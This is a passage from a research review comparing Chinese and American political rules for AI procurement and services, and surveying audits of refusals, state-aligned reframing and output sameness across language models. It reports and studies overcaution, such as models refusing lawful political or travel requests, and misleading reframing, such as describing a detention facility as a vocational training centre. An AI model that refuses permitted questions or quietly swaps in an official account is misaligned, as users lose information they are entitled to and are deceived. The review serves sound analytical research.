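In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04 on applying these principles. The Pentagon issued its own memo on 20 October 2026. Harper reports that the Pentagon memo describes compliance as mandatory and includes three templates for choosing what information to request, asking vendors for it and writing the requirements into contracts. Staff can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The guidance also allows for the possibility that a reseller knows less about a model than its developer does.

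The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for much of the government, wrote a contract clause that mainly protects government data. Drafts of the clause also included a list of "unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the version issued in late September 2026 dropped the ban and most uses of the term "unbiased AI". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and must have it acknowledge uncertainty.

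The government kept the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model less truthful or less capable.

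*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when an agency buys a product with a language model as a material feature and the model handles government data. It does not apply to tools that contractors use only internally. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from the GSA's normal regulations, and the agency still has to go through formal rulemaking.

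### The case for the American rules and the objections

The government presents its rules as a way to increase public trust in AI. An agency that relies on a model for facts has good reason to want accurate answers without a hidden slant. Evidence of left-leaning defaults in some models supports this concern, as do Gemini's historically inaccurate images.

Contractors who commented on the June draft objected mainly to being responsible for models they do not control, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called the idea that it could answer for those models "fundamentally flawed and irrational" and asked the GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, wrote that companies in this position generally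 cannot "guarantee model neutrality" and warned that broad wording might discourage contractors from using AI at all.

Civil-liberties groups were more worried about who decides what counts as ideological. In *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Will quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. McSherry fears officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration could still use the remaining wording to pressure a vendor, but considers the final clause much less open to political abuse than the drafts.

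Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with a "hallelujah." She said the changes show how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and contractually. The clause still requires contractors to provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request.

The repeated Washington Post test shows the technical difficulty, because the measured slant depended heavily on the instructions and the choice of questions. A contractor that does not know which test the government will use cannot know whether its model will pass. It can reduce the risk of failing by training the model to give a cautious overview of every disputed subject, but this makes the model's answers less varied.

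### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | Providers of generative AI to the public on the mainland | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| Position or neutrality | Official values, applied mostly as a list of forbidden content | Neutrality, although the order singles out DEI as a dogma |
| How officials check compliance | Assessments with the provider's own question banks, and filing | Vendors' documents, and tests the government may choose to run |
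| What failure can cost | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws, including criminal law | Suspension or loss of a contract, and removal costs of up to 25% of the affected order under the GSA clause |

The Chinese rules apply much more broadly. An American company can ignore the federal requirements if it does not sell to the government, and it can offer the public a model with any political slant. Any company that wants to serve the Chinese public must follow the Chinese rules. Article 20 of the Measures allows the regulator to have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

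The American rules could still affect ordinary users if a developer retrains its main model to satisfy federal buyers. The developer could instead add a system prompt to the government's version, which would affect only federal staff. This is cheaper and easier to reverse than retraining, so the wider effect may be small. However, a system prompt may not be enough to pass tests whose content the developer cannot predict.

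### Why uneven penalties favour over-restriction

A developer often can't tell in advance whether an answer will break a rule. Let q be the probability that it will, F the cost to the developer of giving a forbidden answer, and R the cost of refusing a harmless question. Refusing is cheaper when:

q × F > (1 − q) × R, or equivalently q > R ÷ (F + R)

If giving a forbidden answer is as bad for a developer as refusing a harmless question, the developer should refuse only when a violation is more likely than not. If a forbidden answer is 99 times as bad, it should refuse whenever the risk is above 1 per cent. It would then refuse all of 1,000 questions that each carry a 2 per cent risk, withholding about 980 harmless answers to prevent about 20 forbidden ones.

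Vague rules increase the effect because they raise q for many questions. A developer can be fairly sure that a recipe does not incite separatism, but less sure that a critical answer about local government does not harm "the national image". An American contractor faces the same uncertainty about what counts as "unsolicited ideological content".

China's assessment sets the same 5 per cent limit for producing illegal content and for refusing harmless questions. After launch, illegal content leads to retraining, a report to the authorities and possibly suspension, but the Measures contain no specific penalty for refusing a harmless question. The refusal limit therefore restrains developers mainly on the questions they put in their own test bank, which may include nothing like a real user's question about a disputed event.

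A model can also be cautious without refusing, by giving only its safest answer. Suppose it has ten answers to a question, all probably legal, and the estimated risk of a violation rises in equal steps from 0.1 per cent for the safest to 1 per cent for the least safe. If it gives each answer equally often, the average risk is 0.55 per cent. Always giving the safest answer cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent, but also cuts the effective number of answers from ten to one. A developer that is penalised for violations and gains nothing from variety would choose the safest answer every time.

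In the United States, a model that declines political questions is unlikely to fail a test for unsolicited ideology. More refusals might count as worse performance under the GSA clause, but that is much less certain than the government's right to suspend the model.

Competition weakens this incentive because users and agencies can switch to a more helpful model, which raises R. The strength of the incentive depends on the ratio of F to R, and no developer has published an estimate of that ratio. Competition probably limits refusals more than sameness, because a user notices a refusal and may leave, but someone who receives the same safe answer as everyone else has no reason to complain.

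## Evidence from models built under political content rules

If a forbidden answer hurts a developer more than an unnecessary refusal does, models from China should often refuse political questions but rarely refuse others. Audits broadly support this, although newer ones find that slanted answers are replacing some refusals. Few audits can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the training text.

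### 145 questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions. They took the questions from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Each model got every question once in each of 100 conversations, in random order. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

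| Model | Refusals | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | about 8% |
| Two Llama 2 and three GPT models (US) | 0–2.8% | 6–10% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. BaiChuan's were the shortest, at 172 characters.

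An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. Some disputed the question, such as one reporting no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Others avoided the subject. When asked about internet censorship, one model wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. A few contained invented facts, such as one describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The rates for the two countries' models overlap on this measure, so it is weaker evidence than the refusals. BaiChuan's low rate may also reflect how few questions it answered.

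Pan and Xu checked two other explanations for the refusals. If censored Chinese text in the training data caused them, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were weaker or more cautious, they should also differ from American models on harmless questions. On 30 less sensitive topics, which people in China can discuss publicly, the gap was much smaller.

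ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was tested in a version released before the 2023 Measures took effect, which is also consistent with regulatory pressure. But its academic origins could explain its openness just as well. The Chinese internet regulator gave more direct evidence of pressure in the report on its 2025 campaign, where it credited companies with blocking politically sensitive content more accurately.

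Pan and Xu warn that their results don't prove the rules caused the refusals. They compared finished models from different companies, and no company has released two versions of a model, one trained with the political requirements and one without. Their figures may also understate the restrictions users in China face, because they queried the models directly rather than through the public apps. In manual tests, they saw services end and delete whole conversations. The restrictions can also block harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

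### The same request, set in China or elsewhere

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that the overall gap in refusals between Chinese and American models depends heavily on which models researchers choose. They gave four models from each country 58 harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, and 58 harmful non-political requests of similar severity. The gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but randomly dividing the eight models into two groups would produce a difference at least that large about 24 per cent of the time. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 percentage points.

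This is consistent with Pan and Xu's findings, because they mostly asked models for information. American developers have their own reasons to block requests for help with a coup, so such requests are a poor way to detect the effect of Chinese rules.

The second experiment compared each model with itself. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, in versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

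| Setting | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a peaceful petition in a Canadian city. It refused otherwise identical requests set in Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels, so general caution can't explain the difference. But American models also refused more often when the setting was China, so this sensitivity is not unique to models built under Chinese law.

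The requests also varied in whether they supported or opposed the government, and in whether they only expressed an opinion or helped to organise other people. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over the three settings:

| | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| For the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Against the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Organising raised refusals by about 27 points, while opposition raised them by 15. In matched requests about non-political activities, organising made a difference of only 8 points. The pattern resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. Refusals also affected both sides, and a supporter who wanted help organising a campaign was refused more often than a critic who wanted help with a statement.

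Still, the models refused 42 per cent of requests that only criticised a government, a higher rate than the pattern on social media would suggest. When asked to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models classified all of them, and they correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. Refusing this broadly is consistent with developers making their models refuse whenever it is unclear what the regulator will accept. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary safety training, or the mix of training data, could have the same effect.

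In Chinese, organising mattered about as much as in English, but the gap between China and foreign countries was about 20 points, compared with 62 in English. The models also deflected far more often, by pointing to official channels or hedging heavily without openly refusing. They did this in 23 per cent of the Chinese answers and 2 per cent of the English ones. These figures are preliminary because only AI reviewers have labelled the Chinese answers so far. They suggest that an audit counting only refusals would make the models look more open in Chinese than they are.

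### From refusal to reframing

China's safety standard limits unnecessary refusals as well as forbidden content, which gives developers a reason to replace refusals with acceptable accounts. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this shift in models that interpret images. The study tested nine models, seven of them Chinese, with 200 core images on subjects such as Hong Kong, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and collected 21,708 responses. It counted a response as state-aligned if the response advanced the Chinese government's account of the subject, even if it also included accurate facts.

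The sample included four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Three-quarters of the state-aligned responses, across all nine models, replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one. Tanks on a Beijing avenue became a military parade, and a detention facility became a vocational training centre. A keyword search that caught 73 per cent of the refusals caught fewer than 5 per cent of these responses, and users may well miss them too.

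Four generations of models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in size and design. The typical answer also grew from about 200 to 800 characters. A longer answer has more room for a sentence that repeats the official account, so length may explain part of the rise. The link to the standard is only a plausible guess, because the refusal limit applies to services and these are models that anyone can download.

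Language models labelled the responses, and they probably missed many state-aligned ones. Judged by the majority view of three human experts, the main model was right about 86 per cent of the responses it flagged but found only 44 per cent of all state-aligned responses. The experts often disagreed about what counted as state-aligned. The difference between countries is less certain than the change within Qwen. Chinese models gave state-aligned responses 3.2 times as often as the two Western models according to the main model's labels, but only 1.6 times as often according to a second model's.

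In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for suppressed content by comparing DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes before answering. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. It returned an error message or a blank reply for only 12 topics. For another 72, its reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with any of the 20 neutral topics tested.

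Different definitions of refusal probably explain much of the gap between the 12 outright failures and the 36 per cent refusal rate that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek. Pan and Xu counted short replies that declined to answer, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as hard refusals. Qiu and colleagues would count a polite refusal that never named the topic among their 72 cases, so not all of these are evasive answers.

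Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the answer that R1's reasoning should have led to, by giving the reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3. Words such as "oversight" and "transparency" were more common in V3's replies, and "innovation" was more common in R1's actual answers. The researchers interpret this as suppression combined with some official rhetoric. But V3's replies also contained "review", "suggestion" and "improve" unusually often, which suggests that V3 sometimes critiqued the reasoning as a piece of writing. The 72 missing topics are therefore better evidence than the vocabulary.

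Companies under the same rules restrict answers in different ways. In the study of political figures by Noels and colleagues, DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about people born in China than about others. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused such questions, but it omitted facts that most other models mentioned, and did so more often than most models. The comparison panel consisted mostly of Western models, so the results may exaggerate omissions by Chinese and Russian models. For people born in China, the panel also agreed on a crime in only 9 of 57 cases.

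The two Russian models in the study, Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. Both sometimes gave the same preset reply to different questions, which points to a filter outside the model. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT offered a link to search results. The refusal pattern suggests that both companies adjust their restrictions for a domestic audience, but the study can't show whether they do so because of a law, pressure from officials or their own caution.

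### State media in the training data

A government's rules bind only the companies within its reach, but developers anywhere can collect the text it publishes. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies tracing how that text influences models.

Researchers gathered about 530,000 newspaper articles based on Chinese government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64 per cent of the total, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came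 from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would remove few of the copies.

The training data of commercial models is secret, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The researchers gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text.

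In the third study, an experiment, researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 model extra training on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same subjects, or on ordinary Chinese web text. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. Llama 2's original training included relatively little Chinese, so the same articles would probably change a large commercial model less.

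The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent on other questions. When language models judged the answers to the questions about China, the figure was 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. The fifth study used questions from real users and found similar results.

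The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a particular language. The less free a country's media, the more favourable GPT and Claude models tended to be to its government when asked in that language instead of English. This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations. The experiment with Llama 2 shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not how much of the slant in commercial models it explains.

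China's content rules do not bind the companies that make GPT and Claude, and China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. GPT models in the Nature study still gave slanted answers in Chinese, so some of the slant that audits find in Chinese models could also arise without any rule about AI. But GPT models refused almost none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. State media in the training data seems to tilt a model's answers without making it refuse, so a gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign models is better evidence of the rules' influence than a gap in slant.

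*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, by Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), measures how much state outlets contribute to training data worldwide. They found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a widely used family of public datasets. Among the English articles, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the latest rise happened because independent public broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages. However, state media, including independent public broadcasters, made up only about 0.2 per cent of all English pages in 2025.

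State media supplies a much larger share of the pages in some smaller languages, at 17.8 per cent for Uyghur, 8.3 per cent for Turkmen and 7.8 per cent for Belarusian. Most of those Uyghur and Belarusian pages come from controlled outlets. The Chinese share is only 0.2 per cent. This is well below the 1.64 per cent in the Nature study, but Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while the Nature study also counted copies elsewhere.

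State media can also affect a model's answers after training. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media before answering questions about disputed territories. The answers moved toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English.

### What the audits show about variety

None of the studies cited here measured how much a model's answers to a political question vary, and rates of refusal or slant are not a substitute for that measurement.

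Two of the studies sampled repeatedly. Yang and colleagues ran each prompt three times, but only to check that their results were stable. The share of state-aligned responses typically varied by about one percentage point between runs. A stable share does not show that the responses resemble each other.

Pan and Xu collected 100 responses to each question from each model, enough to test whether political restrictions make answers more alike, and they have published their data. A researcher could remove the refusals, group the remaining answers by the claims they make and calculate an effective number of answers. The researcher would need to compare sensitive and less sensitive questions within the same model, because ordinary tuning narrows answers on harmless subjects too. If the Chinese models lost much more variety on the sensitive questions than the American models did, political restrictions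 would be a likely cause. However, the results would mostly describe models from 2023, and the random order of the questions may have added some variation.

Political restrictions probably reduce variety on the subjects they cover, but the evidence is indirect and nobody has measured by how much. Preset refusals are identical by design. Deflections tend to send users to the same official channels, and official terms such as "vocational training centre" replace the many ways people might describe a detention facility. Training data could have a similar effect, since newspapers that print the same script add many copies of the same wording. But Qwen's newer answers are about four times as long as its older ones, so they could contain more distinct points even though more of those answers support the official account.

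### Similar within a country, different between countries

National rules could make models from the same country more alike and models from different countries less alike. In the broadest comparison, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using prompts that didn't mention ideology. Each model then rated how positive its own description was in a new conversation.

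The models differed by region in mostly predictable ways. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

But models from the same country also differed considerably. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan differed on whether they favoured the United States and Europe or China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest this is because Baidu concentrates on the domestic market while Alibaba wants to compete internationally. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty.

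Most of the 3,991 people have little connection to anything Chinese rules forbid, so these averages could hide much greater similarity on a few sensitive subjects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested one such subject, the status of Taiwan. To pass a question, a model had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. All the Chinese models failed the test, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini got full marks. This is weak evidence, because the test has only ten questions and Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, scored the answers. The Chinese models' scores also differed. When tested in Chinese, DeepSeek Chat passed five questions and Qwen3 Max passed none.

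The four Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested all refused more often than any of the American ones, but their refusal rates ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. Here too, the rules seem to push companies in the same direction without making their models behave alike.

The language of a prompt can make models from different countries more similar. In the study of image models, the two Western models gave state-aligned responses to 6.4 per cent of prompts in Chinese, about the same as the Chinese models' rate of 7.1 per cent in English. The Chinese models' rate in Chinese was 18.7 per cent. In Ko's study, however, several Chinese models did worse in English. This may be because Ko used the traditional characters common in Taiwan. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified characters, but not in traditional ones.

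Buyl and colleagues collected all their data in late 2024, so they cannot show whether models from different countries are growing further apart. The rise in state-aligned responses across four Qwen generations would widen the gap if Western models had stayed the same, but the study included only one version of each Western model. A proper test would compare pairs of models from the same country with pairs from different countries, using the same questions at several dates.

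Even if the gap is widening, the effect on users depends on which models they can use. Suppose models in two equally large countries each spread their answers about a disputed event evenly over the same three accounts. The first country then requires a fourth, official account, and all its models switch to it. The effective number of accounts across both countries rises from 3 to about 3.5, but for people in the first country who cannot use foreign models, it falls from 3 to 1.

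## Similarity between different models and in what people write with them

Switching models helps a user only if the models differ. Political rules affect a limited range of subjects, but researchers have found that models from competing companies also give similar answers to everyday requests, such as writing slogans or metaphors.

### Real requests with many good answers

The best-known study is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They took 37,426 questions that users had asked GPT-4, kept the 26,070 that allow many different answers, and named this collection Infinity-Chat. More than half ask for creative content. The team gave 100 of these prompts to over 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers with an embedding model. Answers to unrelated prompts had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

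Across the 25 models that the paper covers in detail, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by rival companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of the same phone cases shared whole phrases.

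Unrelated prompts are a weak baseline, so Schaeffer and colleagues used answers from the original study to calculate a stricter one, based on pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt but expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was still 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average between models. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of same-model pairs in one of Jiang's tests. Similarity above this baseline is therefore clearest within single models, and much of the average similarity between models may come from the shared topic and format.

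The content of the answers is better evidence that different models share ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to record what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90 per cent of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, and in 81 per cent of 750 answers from 15 newer ones. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might favour the comparison too.

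*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people by giving three standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from seven developers. The table shows the average distance between two participants' answers, where a larger distance means more variety.

| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for a common object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
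| A chain of associated words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models' answers were about as original as the people's when judged one at a time. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the gap in variety shrank but did not disappear (0.71 for models and 0.85 for people), so differences in format explain only part of it. Some of the people may have secretly used AI, but that would probably have made the human answers look less varied.

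Another test compared five Llama models, all from Meta, with the models from separate developers. The average distance was 0.44 within the Llama family and 0.45 between developers, so switching developers added hardly more variety than switching between Llama models. *IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar pattern in solutions to design problems. Models from several providers mostly suggested digital and technological ones, even with prompts meant to make their ideas more novel.

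### Three years of new models

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models are more alike than older ones. They collected answers from 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026, and grouped the models into nine successive periods. Within each period, they measured the distance between models from different companies. The prompts were ten objects from the unusual-uses test and the 100 Infinity-Chat requests.

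On the unusual-uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Infinity-Chat it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time.

The size of the larger fall is uncertain. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text and did not control for its length. In Wenger and Kenett's study, models looked slightly more alike when the prompt led them to write longer answers, so longer lists from newer models could account for some of the trend. The mix of companies also changed as more entered the market.

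Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that factual claims became more varied over about three years in most model families, though not in Qwen. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. They then split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped the claims by meaning and measured variety by calculating an effective number of claims for each system.

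Both trends can be real, because Wright and colleagues measured the range of claims a single system makes, while Patel and colleagues measured how much different companies' models differed, mostly on creative tasks. Each model could mention more facts over time while different models increasingly mentioned the same ones.

Even the most varied system made a narrower range of claims than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. Few people read that many pages, so this comparison shows what a search makes available rather than what a typical user learns. Letting a model consult web pages before answering made its claims more varied. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, but the method does not check whether claims are true, so mistakes may explain some of the smaller models' variety. On topics tied to a particular country, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better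 than Wikipedia in the local language, which suggests that the models leave out some local knowledge.

### Why models from different companies converge

Models may be similar simply because companies train them on the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large collections built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and to similar training methods. If English-language websites often compare time to a river, every model trained on them will give that comparison a high probability. Shared data probably explains much of the basic similarity, but it explains an increase since 2023 less well, because developers already relied on this kind of text then.

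The metaphor experiments by Fortier and colleagues also suggest that shared data is only part of the explanation. When prompted in an assistant's style, two of the three base models favoured a thief over a river. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from the models in *Artificial Hivemind*, and only 4.5 per cent used a thief. This difference would make sense if later training brought the companies' models closer together, but the evidence is thin because it concerns a single metaphor and the two studies used different prompts and models.

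Models may also be similar because developers train them on other models' outputs, as Olmo 3's developers did. If several companies train on outputs from the same popular model, or collect web pages generated by it, their own models will share its tendencies. Jiang and colleagues list such synthetic text as a possible source of the similarity. The amount of synthetic text increases each year, so unlike ordinary web text, it could also explain why similarity has grown. However, commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much synthetic text contributes.

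Companies could also converge without sharing any text, because raters at different companies probably find many of the same answers conventional and reward them.

Automatic judges may add to the effect. *Artificial Hivemind* compared 31,250 human ratings of answers to Infinity-Chat prompts, from 25 people per item, with scores from six leading reward models and from other language models. The scores matched the average human rating less well when people considered the answers about equally good or disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, which would train an assistant to favour one of them for no good reason.

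Part of this result is a statistical effect. When human ratings hardly differ, more of the remaining difference is due to chance, so even a good judge's scores will correlate less with the ratings. The team also sorted the answers by quality and disagreement, not by how unusual they were, so the test does not show that reward models give unusual ideas lower scores.

Similar safety standards are a less likely cause of these results, because no safety rule forbids suggesting an unusual use for a fork. Safety training could affect these tests only through side effects. Rios-Sialer argues that such effects exist, and that when leading developers deliberately steer their models toward what they consider safe and desirable, they also narrow unrelated outputs. Safety classifiers from Meta and Alibaba do flag many of the same subjects, and safety training may matter more for contested questions,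 which the creativity tests do not cover.

None of these studies gave the same prompts to base models and tuned models from several companies, which could show how much tuning contributes to the similarity. If the outputs of different companies' models were more alike after tuning, tuning would be at least partly responsible.

### Essays written with a base model and a tuned model

The effect of AI help on people's writing depends on how varied the suggestions are. Suppose many residents write to the city about rents, and without help they would divide evenly among ten policies. A third of them take their proposal from an assistant. If the assistant always proposes zoning reform, the effective number of policies in the letters falls from 10 to 7.3. If its suggestions are as varied as the residents' own, the number stays at 10, even though these residents all use the same assistant. It also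 stays at 10 if they use ten assistants in equal numbers and each assistant always proposes a different one of the ten policies.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether tuning a language model makes what people write with it less varied. They hired 38 experienced writers to write essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with davinci, the base version of GPT-3, and one with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The order and topics were random, and the experiment produced 100 essays of each kind.

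Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations of their text. They had to do this at least five times per assisted essay but did not have to accept any of the suggestions. They used the two models about equally, asking for suggestions nine or ten times per essay and accepting one about 70 per cent of the time. The models supplied roughly a third of the final text. Heavier use of one model is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the essays.

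Another language model summarised each essay as a list of about seven main points. Padmakumar and He then compared essays on the same topic and counted how many points and phrases were distinct:

| | Alone | With the base model | With the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of main points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct main points, as a share of all points | 94% | 93% | 88% |
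| Distinct five-word sequences, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The tuned model made the essays significantly more alike, while the base model had no significant effect on their similarity. The share of distinct points depends on how strictly the program groups them, but the tuned model's essays had the lowest share at every setting.

The keystroke records show that the similarity came from the suggestions writers accepted from the tuned model. The text that writers typed themselves was about as varied with either model, so they did not seem to imitate the tuned model. Its five suggestions resembled one another more than the base model's did (0.20 against 0.11 on a measure of shared wording), and the points it contributed were more alike across essays.

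This is the best evidence that tuning can reduce variety in what people write, although the effect was small. Similarity between the essays' main points was about 8 per cent higher with the tuned model than without help. The test treated the essays' scores as independent, but each score depends on the other nine essays on the topic, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. OpenAI also built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so newer training data may explain some of the difference. Because the tuned model had gone through both SFT and preference training, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

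### Writing with AI and without it

Most other studies compare people who use AI with people who work alone. They show what happens when many people use the same tools, but not how much of the effect comes from alignment, because no group used a base model. They also don't compare filtered models with unfiltered ones, so they provide no evidence about content filters.

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 such studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random piece of AI-assisted work would be more similar to other people's than a random piece of unassisted work about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

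The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of improving public transport, as opposed to listing creative uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, and that the effect occurs outside the laboratory. They consider both findings tentative because few studies tested them.

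In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who received story ideas from AI wrote more creative stories, but the stories were also more alike. According to PsyPost's *New study on AI-assisted creativity reveals an interesting social dilemma*, almost all the improvement came from the least creative writers. Because the loss of variety affects readers as a group, a writer deciding whether to use AI has little reason to consider it.

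That loss also depends on how the tool is set up. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extended the experiment with 300 plots that AI wrote as ten different personas, and found that stories written with these plots could stay varied. Stories converge when writers receive similar suggestions, not simply because the writers use AI.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of writing style, covering more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. The researchers first tracked how much the complexity of writing varied in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. The variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although it had already been falling in the abstracts.

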